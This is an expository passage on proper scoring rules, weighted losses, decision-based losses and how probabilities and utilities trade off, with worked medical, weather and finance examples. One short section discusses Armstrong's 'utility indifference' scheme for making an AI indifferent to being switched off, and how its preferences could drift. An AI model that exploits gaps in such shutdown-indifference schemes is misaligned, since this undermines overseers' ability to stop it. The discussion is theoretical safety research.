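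### Weighting outcomes, inputs or actions

"Weighting the loss by what matters" can refer to three operations, each with a different effect on an agent that is free to report anything.

| What the engineer does | Loss | Best report at a 5% posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Weights nothing | −log p(y) | 5% |
| Weights outcomes, 99 to 1 | −w(y) · log p(y) | 84% |
| Weights inputs | −v(x) · log p(y) | 5% |
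| Charges the cost of the action taken | −u(a(p), y) | anything from 1% up |

Weighting outcomes distorts the report under any proper loss, and forecasters knew of the problem long before the X-ray program. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) cites a 2011 result by Gneiting and Ranjan that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, and the best forecast becomes the true distribution tilted by the weights. Critics apply such a weight unwittingly when they judge forecasters only by the disasters that happened. The weight is then one for disasters and zero for everything else, so the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Similarly, if a hospital tested its program only on patients who turned out to have pneumonia, no program could score better than one that always reported 100%. Autor and colleagues observe that in this extreme case, learning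 from the images would not improve the program's score.

A hospital might instead care more about certain patients, such as those with weak immune systems, and count each of their images ten times whether or not they have pneumonia. The weight v(x) now depends on the input x, which the program sees before the outcome is known. The expected loss over all patients is

Σ P(x) · v(x) · [ Σ q(y | x) · ℓ(p(x), y) ]

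with the outer sum over inputs and the inner one over outcomes. If the program can choose its report for each input separately, it can minimise each bracket separately. Within a bracket v(x) is a common factor, like the factor of ten that left the report at 84%. So the best report for every input with a positive weight is the true posterior.

Input weights matter when the program cannot treat every input separately. Suppose it has to report a single probability of pneumonia for two equally large groups of patients, one with a 5% probability and the other with 1%. Without weights, the best shared report under log loss is 3%. If errors on the first group count nine times as much, the best report is 4.6%, and if errors on the second group count nine times as much, it is 1.4%. The report becomes more accurate for the group with more weight and less accurate for the other.

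In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of weight one has. Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 10 to patients who go into intensive care within a week of the scan, and 1 to everyone else. Although this weight is assigned to patients, it carries some information about the outcome that wasn't available to the program at the time of the scan, because pneumonia is one of the things that put people in intensive care. For a given input, the program behaves as though each outcome had the average weight of the patients with that input and that outcome. If, among patients with the same input, 40% of those with pneumonia go into intensive care and 5% of the others do, the average weights are 4.6 and 1.45, and the program reports a 14% probability of pneumonia when the posterior is 5%. The report matches the posterior only if, among patients with the same input, the average weight is the same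 for every outcome.

### Losses that come from decisions

The remaining operation does not multiply a prediction loss at all. The agent reports p, someone takes the action a(p) that would be best if p were right, and the loss is whatever that action costs:

S(p, y) = −u(a(p), y)

This is a proper scoring rule for any decision problem because, as in the doctor's case, no action has a higher expected utility under the posterior q than a(q). Regret is also proper, because it differs from S only by an amount that depends on the truth and the posterior, and the agent's report cannot change either.

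Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, used this construction to argue that a forecaster's loss should come from the decisions the forecast is for. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) applies it to public health, scoring a forecast by the loss that results from allocating resources based on it. This score is proper by the argument just given. The converse also holds. Leonard Savage had connected proper scoring with maximising utility by 1971, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states that a loss is a proper scoring rule if and only if some decision problem produces it. To get from a proper loss to a decision problem, let the possible actions be the reports themselves and let the utility of each be minus its loss. Because the loss is proper, the best action is to report one's real probabilities.

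Weighted log loss and the doctor's decision loss both include the factor of 99, but only weighted log loss distorts the report. There, the 99 multiplies a penalty on the reported number, so the agent does best by changing that number. In the decision loss, the 99 has already set the 1% threshold that turns the report into an action, so an agent that also raised its report would be applying the 99 twice. Autor and colleagues describe their approach as combining proper losses into an improper one, whereas earlier authors had broken proper losses down into the losses from decisions.

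*Properization* (2018) shows that almost any scoring rule becomes proper if the scorer first replaces the forecaster's report with the one that would have the best expected score if the forecaster's probability were correct. For weighted log loss, the forecaster would report 5%, the scorer would change this to 84%, and the penalty would be −99 · log 0.84 or −log 0.16, depending on the patient. A forecaster who believes 5% can't expect to gain by reporting anything else, because the scorer already makes the best adjustment for them.

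When there are only a few options, many reported probabilities have the same decision loss, as 2% and 60% did for the doctor. A continuous choice can remove these ties. If the doctor could set a dose anywhere between 0 and 1, and the harm were the squared distance between the dose and the patient's state, the best dose would equal the posterior and the decision loss would be squared error. But few real choices have this form. Granger and Machina conclude that squared error implies highly restrictive and rather unrealistic preferences, and that the usual defence of it, as a local approximation, fails.

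### Proper losses as mixtures of decisions

Log loss has no ties, but unlike the doctor's decision loss, it has no obvious connection to any decision. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) introduces a way to compare forecasters that covers both losses, and its representation of proper losses explains how the two are related.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, builds up the result from a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. Any choice between two options comes down to a threshold and a stake. The doctor's costs of 99 and 1 amount to a threshold of 1% with a stake of 100, since a missed case costs 0.99 × 100 and a false alarm 0.01 × 100. With a stake of 1, the loss for a threshold c is

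1 − c if the event happens and the report was at or below c
c if it does not happen and the report was above c

and zero otherwise. Now suppose the agent does not know which decision it will face. Let m(c) be how likely each threshold is, multiplied by the stake it expects there. Averaging over thresholds gives

ℓ(p, yes) = ∫ (1 − c) · m(c) dc, for c from p to 1
ℓ(p, no) = ∫ c · m(c) dc, for c from 0 to p

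Any loss of this form is proper, as an average of proper losses. To see when it is strictly proper, take the slope of the expected loss with respect to the report:

−q · (1 − p) · m(p) + (1 − q) · p · m(p) = (p − q) · m(p)

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = q. If m is positive at almost every threshold, that is the only minimum. An agent that cannot rule out any decision should therefore report its real probability. Schervish showed that, conversely, every proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of this kind, apart from some technical exceptions.

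The familiar losses correspond to particular mixtures. Setting m(c) = 2 everywhere gives (1 − p)² for yes and p² for no, which is squared error. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the same integral. Levinstein's example is a bet that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. Log loss comes from m(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest near 0 and 1 and gives a 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold.

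This explains why log loss and regret ranked the doctor's reports differently. Log loss penalises a report of 60% more than one of 0.5% because an agent relying on the 60% report would act wrongly at any of the many thresholds between 5% and 60%. The doctor with one decision to make doesn't face those thresholds, but the one with the dangerous drug does.

Any two strictly proper losses have the same best report but can rank the other reports differently, as *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) points out for weighted and unweighted scores in general. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.5% for the patient with a 5% posterior and another reports 15%. The first has the lower excess expected loss under squared error (0.002 against 0.010), but the second has the lower one under log loss (0.05 against 0.07). The second report is also better for the doctor's decision here, since it leads to treatment and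 the first does not.

Levinstein advises choosing the loss by the decisions one expects to face. A 1% chance of a house fire calls for different insurance than a 0.01% chance, so something like log loss seems right, although whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million makes no practical difference. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the chance is near a half. The advice assumes that actions and beliefs do not affect the event, and that the agent has some idea of what its forecasts will be used for. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adapts the mixture to medicine by fixing the ratio of costs and averaging over populations in which the condition is more or less common. It also cites the statistician David Hand's warning about the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of how well a program ranks patients. For a calibrated program, this measure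 corresponds to a mixture over cost ratios that nobody would choose deliberately.

Decisions with more than two options fit the same scheme. When the doctor can treat, observe or send home, the best action changes twice, at posteriors of about 0.5% and 3.1%. The problem is equivalent to two simple decisions. The first is whether to keep the patient rather than send them home, with a loss of 80 for a miss and 0.4 for a false alarm. The second is whether to treat, with a loss of 19 for a miss and 0.6 for a false alarm. The losses for misses add up to the original 99, and those for false alarms add up to the original 1. The mixture m has a stake of 80.4 on the lower threshold, 19.6 on the higher one and zero elsewhere.

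Savage described proper losses using H(q), the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve at each posterior q. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this as essentially equivalent to Schervish's mixture. If the agent reports p whatever the posterior, its expected loss is a straight line in q that touches H at q = p. H is concave, so the line never passes below it, and reporting the true posterior is always best. For the doctor with two options, H(q) is the smaller of 99q and 1 − q, two straight lines that meet at 1%. All reports on the same side of 1% share a line, so they tie. For log loss, H is curved everywhere, so no two reports share a line. The amount of curvature in H at each point is m.

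The curve also works for any number of outcomes, while the mixture over thresholds works only for two, because larger sets of outcomes have no single scale on which to place a threshold. According to *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), the elementary losses with three or more outcomes are so varied that some come arbitrarily close to any proper loss, so breaking a loss down into them would simplify little.

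An engineer who wants truthful reports about a yes-or-no event cannot multiply one side of log loss by 99 and leave the other alone. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, proves that once the score for "yes" is fixed, properness determines the score for "no", apart from a constant and a possible extra penalty for reporting complete certainty. If the loss for a pneumonia patient is −99 · log p, the loss for a healthy one must therefore be −99 · log(1 − p) plus a constant.

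The engineer can still use a truthful loss that favours the doctor's kind of decision, by giving more weight to low thresholds. Weighted log loss does this when the scorer does the tilting. Gans's formula for the curvature of this version implies that, with weights of 99 and 1, m(c) is the log loss mixture multiplied by 99/(1 + 98c). The multiplier is 50 at the doctor's threshold of 1%, about 2 at a threshold of 50%, and close to 1 for decisions that require near-certainty.

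## Which beliefs and utilities can stand in for each other

A doctor who thinks a disease is 84% likely and minds both mistakes equally makes the same choice as a doctor who thinks it is 5% likely and minds a missed case 99 times as much as a false alarm. This follows from how expected utility combines beliefs with utilities, and doesn't depend on log loss or training. It raises the question of how far anyone could tell the two doctors apart.

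### Probability times what is at stake

Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, a and b, and its choice does not affect which state s is the true one. It prefers a when

Σ P(s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] > 0, summing over the states s

Each state contributes one number, its probability times the difference the choice would make in that state. Halving the probability and doubling the difference leaves that number unchanged.

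The organiser of an outdoor concert, for example, has to decide whether to hire a tent. The chance of rain is 20%.

| Utility | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5 | 8 |
| No tent | 2 | 9 |

The tent is worth 3 more than no tent if it rains and 1 less if it stays dry. The expected gain from hiring it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the organiser does not hire it.

In *Utility vs Probability*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong looks for a way to make an AI system act as if some event X were more likely than it really thinks. Giving the system a false belief would be dangerous, he argues, partly because the belief might not last. Write Δ(X) for the utility difference between two actions if X happens and Δ(¬X) for the difference if it doesn't. An agent with doubled odds on X would expect a gain of

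[2P(X) · Δ(X) + P(¬X) · Δ(¬X)] / Ω, where Ω = 2P(X) + P(¬X)

Ω only rescales the new probabilities to sum to one, so it cannot change which action is better. The numerator is also the expected utility an agent calculates if it keeps its original probabilities and doubles every utility in the worlds where X happens. Doubling the organiser's odds of rain, from 1:4 to 1:2, gives a probability of one third and an expected gain of 1/3. Doubling the utilities in the rain column instead gives 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, which is 1/3 times an Ω of 1.2. Either change leads the organiser to hire the tent, but after the second, the organiser still thinks the chance of rain is 20%.

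The multiplier can be zero or any positive number. If it is zero, all the utilities in the rain column become zero, and the organiser plans as though rain were impossible. Armstrong treats an earlier proposal, *utility indifference*, as this limiting case. It aims to make an AI system indifferent to whether a certain event happens, such as someone switching it off. The system's actions make no difference to its utility in the worlds where the event happens, so it chooses them as if those worlds did not exist, while its beliefs about those worlds stay accurate.

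### Copying a belief and copying a desire

A commenter on Armstrong's post, who had been working on the same idea, asks when this kind of substitution is possible in general. There are n possible worlds with prior probabilities p, two actions, and m outcomes with utilities u. A matrix M records how the choice of action changes the chance of each outcome in each world:

M_ij = P(outcome j | world i, action 1) − P(outcome j | world i, action 0)

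Multiplying M by u gives one number per world, the expected utility difference between the actions there. If the agent then makes an observation that has probability l_i in world i, it prefers action 1 when

Σ l_i · p_i · (Mu)_i > 0

The agent's response to every possible observation therefore depends only on the list p∗Mu, where ∗ means multiplying entry by entry. For the concert organiser the list is (0.6, −0.8).

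Copying a change of belief with a change of utility means finding utilities u′ that satisfy

Mu′ = (p ÷ p′) ∗ Mu

where p is the belief to copy and p′ is the belief the agent keeps. Suppose a second organiser has the same utilities as the first but thinks the chance of rain is 50%, which gives the list (1.5, −0.5). The first organiser can match it and still believe 20%, by caring 7.5 about having the tent in the rain and 0.625 about not having it in the dry. The two would then make the same choice after any weather forecast.

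The substitution can fail in two ways. If the agent gives a world zero probability, no stake there is large enough to affect the choice. The list of outcomes may also be too coarse. Suppose the only outcomes are winning and not winning a prize, and each of two actions wins in a different one of two worlds. With a prize worth v, p∗Mu is (v · p₁, −v · p₂), so the agent bets on the likelier world however much it wants the prize, and no change to v will imitate a different belief. If the choice matters in every world, copying any change of belief takes at least n + 1 outcomes for n worlds, because the chances in each row of M add up to zero. The commenter has this backwards in expecting the method to work in most practical cases because there will be more worlds than outcomes. In the prize example, counting "prize in world 1" and "prize in world 2" as different outcomes, and doing the same for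 losing, gives four outcomes, which is enough.

In the other direction, the obstacle is more basic, because probabilities cannot be negative. Suppose a rival wants the concert to flop and would like a tent only if it stays dry, with utility differences of −3 for rain and 1 for dry weather. At a 20% chance of rain, the rival's list is (−0.6, 0.8). An organiser with differences of 3 and −1 could match it only by giving rain a probability of −0.2. A belief can still reproduce a single choice, since the rival wants the tent and so does an organiser who thinks rain is 50% likely. But a forecast of heavy rain would make that organiser surer of hiring the tent and make the rival decide against it. Weighting the doctor's outcomes has the same limit, since positive weights can make a doctor more or less willing to treat but cannot make one prefer to treat only the healthy.

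When two utility functions disagree in just one state, an extreme belief can nearly stand in for the difference. Someone who dislikes tents in any weather and an organiser who is certain it won't rain behave the same way until it rains. A belief about how the actions work can remove even that difference. An organiser who thinks that tents collapse in the rain will leave the tent at home on wet days, without any change in utilities. The commenter rules this out by treating M as known in advance, and the impossibility result holds only for agents who agree on M.

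### The convention behind Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem seems to avoid the problem, because it gives anyone who satisfies its axioms exactly one probability distribution. It manages this by assuming *state-independent utility*, meaning that a given consequence is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, any probabilities q that leave no state out will do just as well, as long as the utilities in each state are multiplied by p(s)/q(s):

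Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s))

where f(s) is what the act f yields in state s. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the rescaled pair satisfies every one of Savage's axioms, including those intended to secure state-independence. They require only that a person rank consequences in the same order in every state, and a positive multiplier leaves the order alone. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that the assumption has no behavioural content.

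*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it gains her $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses her $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think the chance of continued paralysis is 10%. But she values money more if she can spend it with him. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, the same indifference means that she puts the chance at 25%.

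The choice of currency can have the same effect, as in an example Baccelli takes from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose someone whose utility is linear in money is indifferent between winning $100 if an event happens and winning $100 if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they give the event a probability of one half. Now suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. The same person is then indifferent between winning 100 euros if the event happens and 50 euros if it doesn't, so if we instead assume that a euro is worth the same either way, the probability is one third.

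Herman Rubin accepted this result in his 1987 axioms for rational behaviour instead of assuming it away. Under the axioms, a person who evaluates actions consistently within each state must combine the states by a weighted sum of their utilities, but the axioms do not separate the weights from the utilities they multiply. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had tried in the 1920s to avoid the difficulty by using an "ethically neutral" event, one the person is indifferent to. Baccelli answers that a person can be indifferent to an event and still value money differently depending on whether it happens, so Ramsey's approach also assumes what it was supposed to establish. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along.

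### Market prices as tilted probabilities

In finance, people work with a mixture of belief and utility every day. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession next year and an extra dollar is worth three times as much to a typical household in a recession as in a boom. Tilting the probabilities by the value of a dollar in each state gives

0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

Ignoring interest, the household would pay up to 43 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is a recession. Economists call the 43% a *risk-neutral probability*, because someone who believed it and did not mind risk would pay the same price. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium*, describe such probabilities as products of probabilities and marginal utilities (the value of one more dollar).

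The tilt makes calculation easier, because anyone who uses 43% can add up dollars without thinking about utility again. The Minneapolis Fed's *Market-Based Probabilities* recommends these figures to policymakers, on the grounds that they should weigh possible futures as a typical household would. Suppose a policy gains each household $2 in a recession and costs it $1 in a boom. At a 20% chance of recession the policy loses 40 cents on average, but at 43% it gains 29 cents, and the household does want it, because the money arrives when it is most needed. The method works only for small changes, because a policy large enough to end the recession would also change what a dollar was worth in it, and the 43% would no longer apply.

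Someone who reads 43% as a forecast will expect too many recessions. The price does not show whether traders think recessions are common or merely dread them. Anyone who tries to infer a person's values from their choices faces the same ambiguity.

### Events that include one's own actions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated a person's own actions as events with probabilities, like the weather. Each event E has a probability P(E) and a desirability V(E), which is the expected utility given that E happens. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences can be represented this way. The main requirement is that if A and B cannot both happen and A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks between them (Bolker 1998).

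In this framework probability and utility can mix in a way that Savage's does not allow. A 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov, *Bayesian utility*, shows how by defining Q(E) = P(E) · V(E), so that

V(E) = Q(E) / P(E)

P and Q are both additive over events that cannot both happen. Each event can be drawn as an arrow on a graph, with P as its horizontal coordinate and Q as its vertical one, and better events have arrows with greater slopes. Rotating every arrow by the same angle changes all the probabilities and desirabilities but preserves the ranking of events, as long as no arrow passes the vertical.

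Abram Demski works through a case in *Probability is real and value is complex*, crediting the geometry to Scott Garrabrant. A traveller can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller gives all four combinations the same probability. A turn of 30° produces these figures, after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one:

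| Path and destination | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Right, bandits | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right, village | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |
| Left, swamp | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |

Before the turn, going left had a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25. After it, the desirabilities are 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. The good destinations have become less likely and more valuable. The arrows can only turn so far, because a turn of 45° would reduce the probability of the golden city to zero. If utilities had no upper or lower bound, the arrows could not turn at all.

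We can still infer something about probability from preferences. Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c, but prefers "b or c" to "a or c". We would expect this if b were much likelier than a, because c would then carry less weight in "b or c" than in "a or c". With probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% and desirabilities of 3, 2 and 0, "a or c" has a desirability of 0.75 and "b or c" has 1.33. These preferences could not occur if a were at least as likely as b, so b is likelier than a under any permissible transformation of the probabilities and desirabilities.

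Oddly, the traveller's path has become evidence about the world in Demski's table, and someone who goes left is now 75% likely to be in Right World. A commenter objects that a traveller who thinks the choice of path has no connection with the kind of world must give "left, golden city" and "left, swamp" equal probability, whereas after the rotation they have 11% and 32%. Demski grants that this is counterintuitive and knows that other axioms, such as Savage's, rule the rotation out, but he regards that as cheating. The commenter seems to have the better case when the traveller knows how paths and worlds are connected, because that knowledge is about causes and the traveller had it before ranking anything. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem like Bolker's that starts from judgments of probability as well as preferences, so the probabilities no longer have to be derived from preferences alone.

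Demski puts less weight on the rotation than on the conclusion he draws from it about utility. In Jeffrey's framework, an agent can have an expected value for every event without having a utility function over complete descriptions of the world. He finds this closer to how people think, since comparing two events is fairly easy but comparing two entire worlds is nearly impossible.

### When the agent can change the odds

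Armstrong's substitution requires an event that the agent cannot affect. Doubling the organiser's utilities in the rain column gives 10 for a tent in the rain, against 9 for no tent on a dry day. An organiser who could control the weather would now make it rain and hire the tent, despite originally preferring dry weather by 9 to 5. If the organiser had first subtracted 9 from every utility, so that the best outcome was zero, the rain column would read −4 and −7, and doubling it would make the organiser more averse to rain than before. The choice of zero makes no difference when the organiser cannot affect the weather, but it determines whether an organiser who can affect it wants rain. Actually believing that the odds of rain had doubled would not change which weather the organiser preferred.

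Armstrong considers repairing this by adding a constant to the utilities in one column so that rain and dry weather have equal expected utility, leaving the agent no reason to bring about either. But he points out that the constant depends on the agent's own probabilities, so nobody can calculate it without access to them, and that the expected utilities may not stay equal. For example, an AI system might be indifferent to how a coin lands until a person it dislikes bets on heads, and then prefer tails. Avoiding this requires a separate constant for every circumstance that could arise before the coin lands, which accounts for much of the complexity of utility indifference.

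The same sensitivity can help an observer. Suppose one of a person's options makes rain 20% likely and another makes it 50% likely. A rival account of the person's choices would have to rescale the utilities by a factor k₁ in the rain and k₂ in the dry, and divide the probabilities by the same factors. For the new probabilities to sum to one under both options,

0.2/k₁ + 0.8/k₂ = 1 and 0.5/k₁ + 0.5/k₂ = 1

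The only solution is k₁ = k₂ = 1, so no rival account exists. Baccelli proves this for any finite number of states, provided the person's options offer as many linearly independent distributions as there are states. The main idea goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961. The proof assumes that influencing the state carries no disutility, or the same disutility however it is done. It also excludes utilities that depend on the state in a different way for each option, because the original problem would then return for each option separately.

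Baccelli shows that a person's choices can reveal their beliefs even when they have no influence over events, contrary to what Drèze and others held. Some such people judge each option by the least favourable of several probability distributions, so they use different probabilities for different options, and the same algebra can identify their beliefs. The argument does not cover ordinary expected utility maximisers who cannot affect events.

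Tsakas reaches them with a weaker assumption. Suppose a trial gives the husband either a new drug or a placebo, with a 50% chance of each, and his wife doesn't know which. Once she knows whether he recovered, she has no reason to care which he took. A bet on the drug that counts only if he recovers therefore reveals her belief, because a dollar is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses. Suppose such bets show that she thinks he had the drug with probability 6/11 if he recovers and 2/7 if he doesn't. The overall chance of the drug is 50%, so she must think he will recover with probability 82.5%. By Bayes' theorem, she then puts his chance of recovery on the placebo at 75%. Her probability of continued paralysis without the drug is therefore 25%, and the 10% was wrong. Tsakas still assumes something about her values, but it is easier to believe that she doesn't care about the drug,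 given the outcome, than that she doesn't care about her husband's health.

### What evidence does to a tilt

Observing more does not, by itself, expose a tilt. Tilting the hospital's 1% rate of pneumonia by 99 to 1 gives a prior of exactly 50%. A shadow on the scan is 5.2 times as likely with pneumonia as without it, so a doctor who starts from 50% and updates by Bayes' theorem gets odds of 5.2 to 1, or 84%. This is the number that comes from updating first and tilting afterwards. In general, with h as the hypothesis, x as the evidence and w(h) as the weight,

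w(h) · P(h) · P(x | h) = w(h) · [P(h) · P(x | h)]

Updating leaves the weights unchanged, so the odds between two hypotheses stay wrong by the same factor however much evidence comes in. Nau shows that risk-neutral probabilities also follow Bayes' rule, without anyone having to identify the "true" prior, provided that the person has no stake in the experiment and no influence over it once the hypothesis is fixed.

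*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* contains an apparent counterexample. A founder whose startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion would feel more comfortable believing it has a 90% chance of making $1 billion, which has the same expected value. Then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed. The true probability rises to 18% and the expected value to $1.64 billion. The comfortable belief rises only to 95%, but it would have to reach 164% to match that expected value.

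The founder made only half of the necessary adjustments. Suppose the alternative is a certain $1 billion. If the founder raises the probability of success from 10% to 90%, every payoff in that state must be divided by nine, including the certain billion. The probability of failure falls by a factor of nine, so every payoff in that state must be multiplied by nine. The startup is then worth 0.9 and the alternative 0.9/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, the same values as under the original probabilities. After the evidence they are worth 0.95 and 0.58, and the ratio between them is the correct 1.64. The inflated probability can still give the right comparison after new evidence, but only if the founder recalculates the value of every alternative, which is a lot of work if the only benefit is comfort.

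The tilt makes predictions worse. A doctor with a 50% prior expects to see a shadow on 31% of scans, but one appears on only 10.4%. This error adds an average of 0.12 to the log loss for each new patient, before anyone has made a medical decision. If the doctor also predicts the diagnosis, the added loss averages 0.64 per patient, and it continues indefinitely if the doctor returns to the tilted prior for each new patient. For a single unknown fact, the added loss is limited. However many tests the doctor runs on one patient, the tilt adds at most log 1.98, or 0.68, to the total loss from predicting the results, because the tests eventually lead to the same conclusion from either prior.

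A doctor who learned from this record would lower the prior to 1%, which would remove the tilt. With utilities that treat both mistakes alike, the doctor would then send home the patient with a 5% posterior. The tilted belief leads to good decisions only if the doctor doesn't update it on the hospital's statistics, or reapplies the factor of 99 for every patient.

An observer who knows how often shadows appear can also check whether a person's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior, as they should. The accurate doctor's posteriors of 5% with a shadow and 0.5% without average 1%, which equals the prior. The tilted doctor's posteriors of 84% and 35% average 40% instead of 50%. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that choices alone can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities when those choices vary with what people have learned. It is enough to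 know how often people choose each option under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other.

### One quantity or two

Nesov concludes from his formula that nothing about P is inherently epistemic. He calls a prior "half of preference", so nobody can settle which prior is right without also settling what is worth wanting. According to Baccelli, Nau holds that true probability makes sense only if we treat it as a primitive and accept people's unsupported word for it. Both are right about choices among acts whose results the person cannot influence, because those choices determine only the product of probability and utility, and any way of splitting that product is a convention.

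The case for keeping probability and utility separate rests on decisions outside that setting. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two donors who each decide that funding research on AI safety is worth as much as saving a billion lives. April thinks the research has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion people. Autumn thinks the chance is 0.001% and that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion. Probability times utility is the same for both, so they donate the same amount. But if each were offered a small bet at 20 to 1 that the research will work, April would take it and Autumn would not, assuming that a few dollars are worth about as much to them either way. And if they learned of another project that would protect distant generations, only Autumn would have a new reason to give.

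Defenders of a single quantity can correctly reply that some rescaling will fit any list of choices, however long, if the utilities can vary with every detail. But such utilities don't help predict the next scan. The hospital's record fixes the rate of pneumonia at 1% regardless of anyone's preferences, and a doctor who departs from that rate incurs extra log loss on observations that may not matter to anybody. Where such a record exists, probability therefore has a standard that doesn't depend on utility.

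Nesov's view is more plausible for hypotheses that no observation could tell apart. Such hypotheses predict the same data, so evidence never changes their relative odds, and a log score can't penalise any choice of those odds. A prior that favours one of them could therefore express a belief that it is more likely, or just a greater concern for what happens if it is true. Jaynes would have said that equal information still requires equal priors, but he could not have appealed to frequencies to support this.

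For ordinary decisions, an agent also needs a way to learn the right combination of probabilities and utilities. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* observes that, although one can be traded against the other, nobody knows a better way to do this than getting each right separately.

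## Inference with exponentiated utilities

Weighting the X-ray program's log loss in effect multiplied each probability by a utility. Statisticians, engineers and neuroscientists also multiply probabilities by the exponential of a utility. This exponential arises when an agent tries to keep its expected loss low but is penalised for moving away from its initial probabilities.

### Expected loss plus a penalty for change

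Let h stand for the options an agent is weighing up, which may be hypotheses or actions, and let L(h) be the loss from each. The agent starts from a *baseline* π(h), a set of probabilities over the options, and chooses new probabilities p to minimise

Σ p(h) · L(h) + (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ π)

Without the second term, the agent would put all its probability on the option with the lowest loss. The number λ determines how cheaply it can depart from the baseline. To find the minimum, define

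g(h) = π(h) · exp(−λL(h)) / Z, where Z = Σ π(h) · exp(−λL(h))

Replacing π(h) · exp(−λL(h)) by Z · g(h) turns the quantity to minimise into

(1/λ) · KL(p ‖ g) − (1/λ) · log Z

The last term does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only when p = g, so g is the only minimiser. It is the baseline multiplied by exp(−λL) and normalised. Statisticians call g a *Gibbs posterior* and the method *generalised Bayes*, because Bayes' theorem is a special case. If λ is 1 and L(h) is the log loss of hypothesis h on the data x, −log P(x | h), then g(h) is the ordinary posterior, π(h) · P(x | h) / P(x).

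For a patient whose scan shows a shadow, the losses are 0.65 for pneumonia and 2.30 for no pneumonia. If the baseline probability of pneumonia is 1%, λ = 1 gives the usual posterior of 5%. Setting λ to 2 gives 21%, the same posterior a doctor would reach after two independent scans that both showed the shadow.

The same formula works for actions if the loss is the negative of expected utility. Suppose the doctor's baseline probabilities are 50% for treating and 50% for sending the patient home, and λ is 0.1. The table compares the resulting probability of treating with the linear weighted report, again at a posterior of 5%.

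| Utilities | Linear report for treating | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 99 for finding a case, 1 for clearing a healthy patient | 84% | 60% |
| The same, times 10 | 84% | 98% |
| The same as the first row, plus 10 | 58% | 60% |
| Costs of −99 and −1 | none | 60% |

The exponential tilt depends only on the gap between the two expected utilities, so adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it. Utilities can also be negative, because exponentials are always positive. Multiplying every utility by ten does change the tilt, just as multiplying λ by ten would. Linear weighting is affected by adding a constant but not by rescaling. Neither change affects the ranking by expected utility, so the agent's preferences don't determine the zero an engineer has to choose for linear weights or the unit they have to choose for exponential ones.

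### Beliefs and rules for choosing

A Gibbs posterior is a list of probabilities, but it need not be anyone's belief. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish a *belief posterior*, which comes from conditioning a probability model on data, from a *decision posterior*, which is a rule for choosing among options at random after seeing the data. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is a belief posterior only if the loss has the form

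L(h, x) = −(1/λ) · log P(x | h) + c(x)

where P(x | h) is a genuine likelihood and c(x) depends on the data alone. In other words, the loss must be log loss, up to scale and a term that is the same for every hypothesis. To check a given loss, take exp(−λL) and multiply it by some factor for each possible x. If no choice of factors makes the total over x equal to one under every hypothesis, the loss fails.

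Some losses that look like pure expressions of preference are equivalent to likelihoods. Suppose the captain reads a fuel gauge and assigns each hypothesis about the remaining fuel a loss of 9 for every hour it lies above the reading and 1 for every hour below. This loss depends only on how far the hypothesis is above or below the reading, so the exponentiated negative loss, summed over all possible readings, is the same under every hypothesis. The captain ends up with the posterior of someone who thinks the gauge reads too high nine times out of ten. The update alone therefore doesn't show whether the captain wants to avoid overestimating the fuel or believes the gauge tends to read high.

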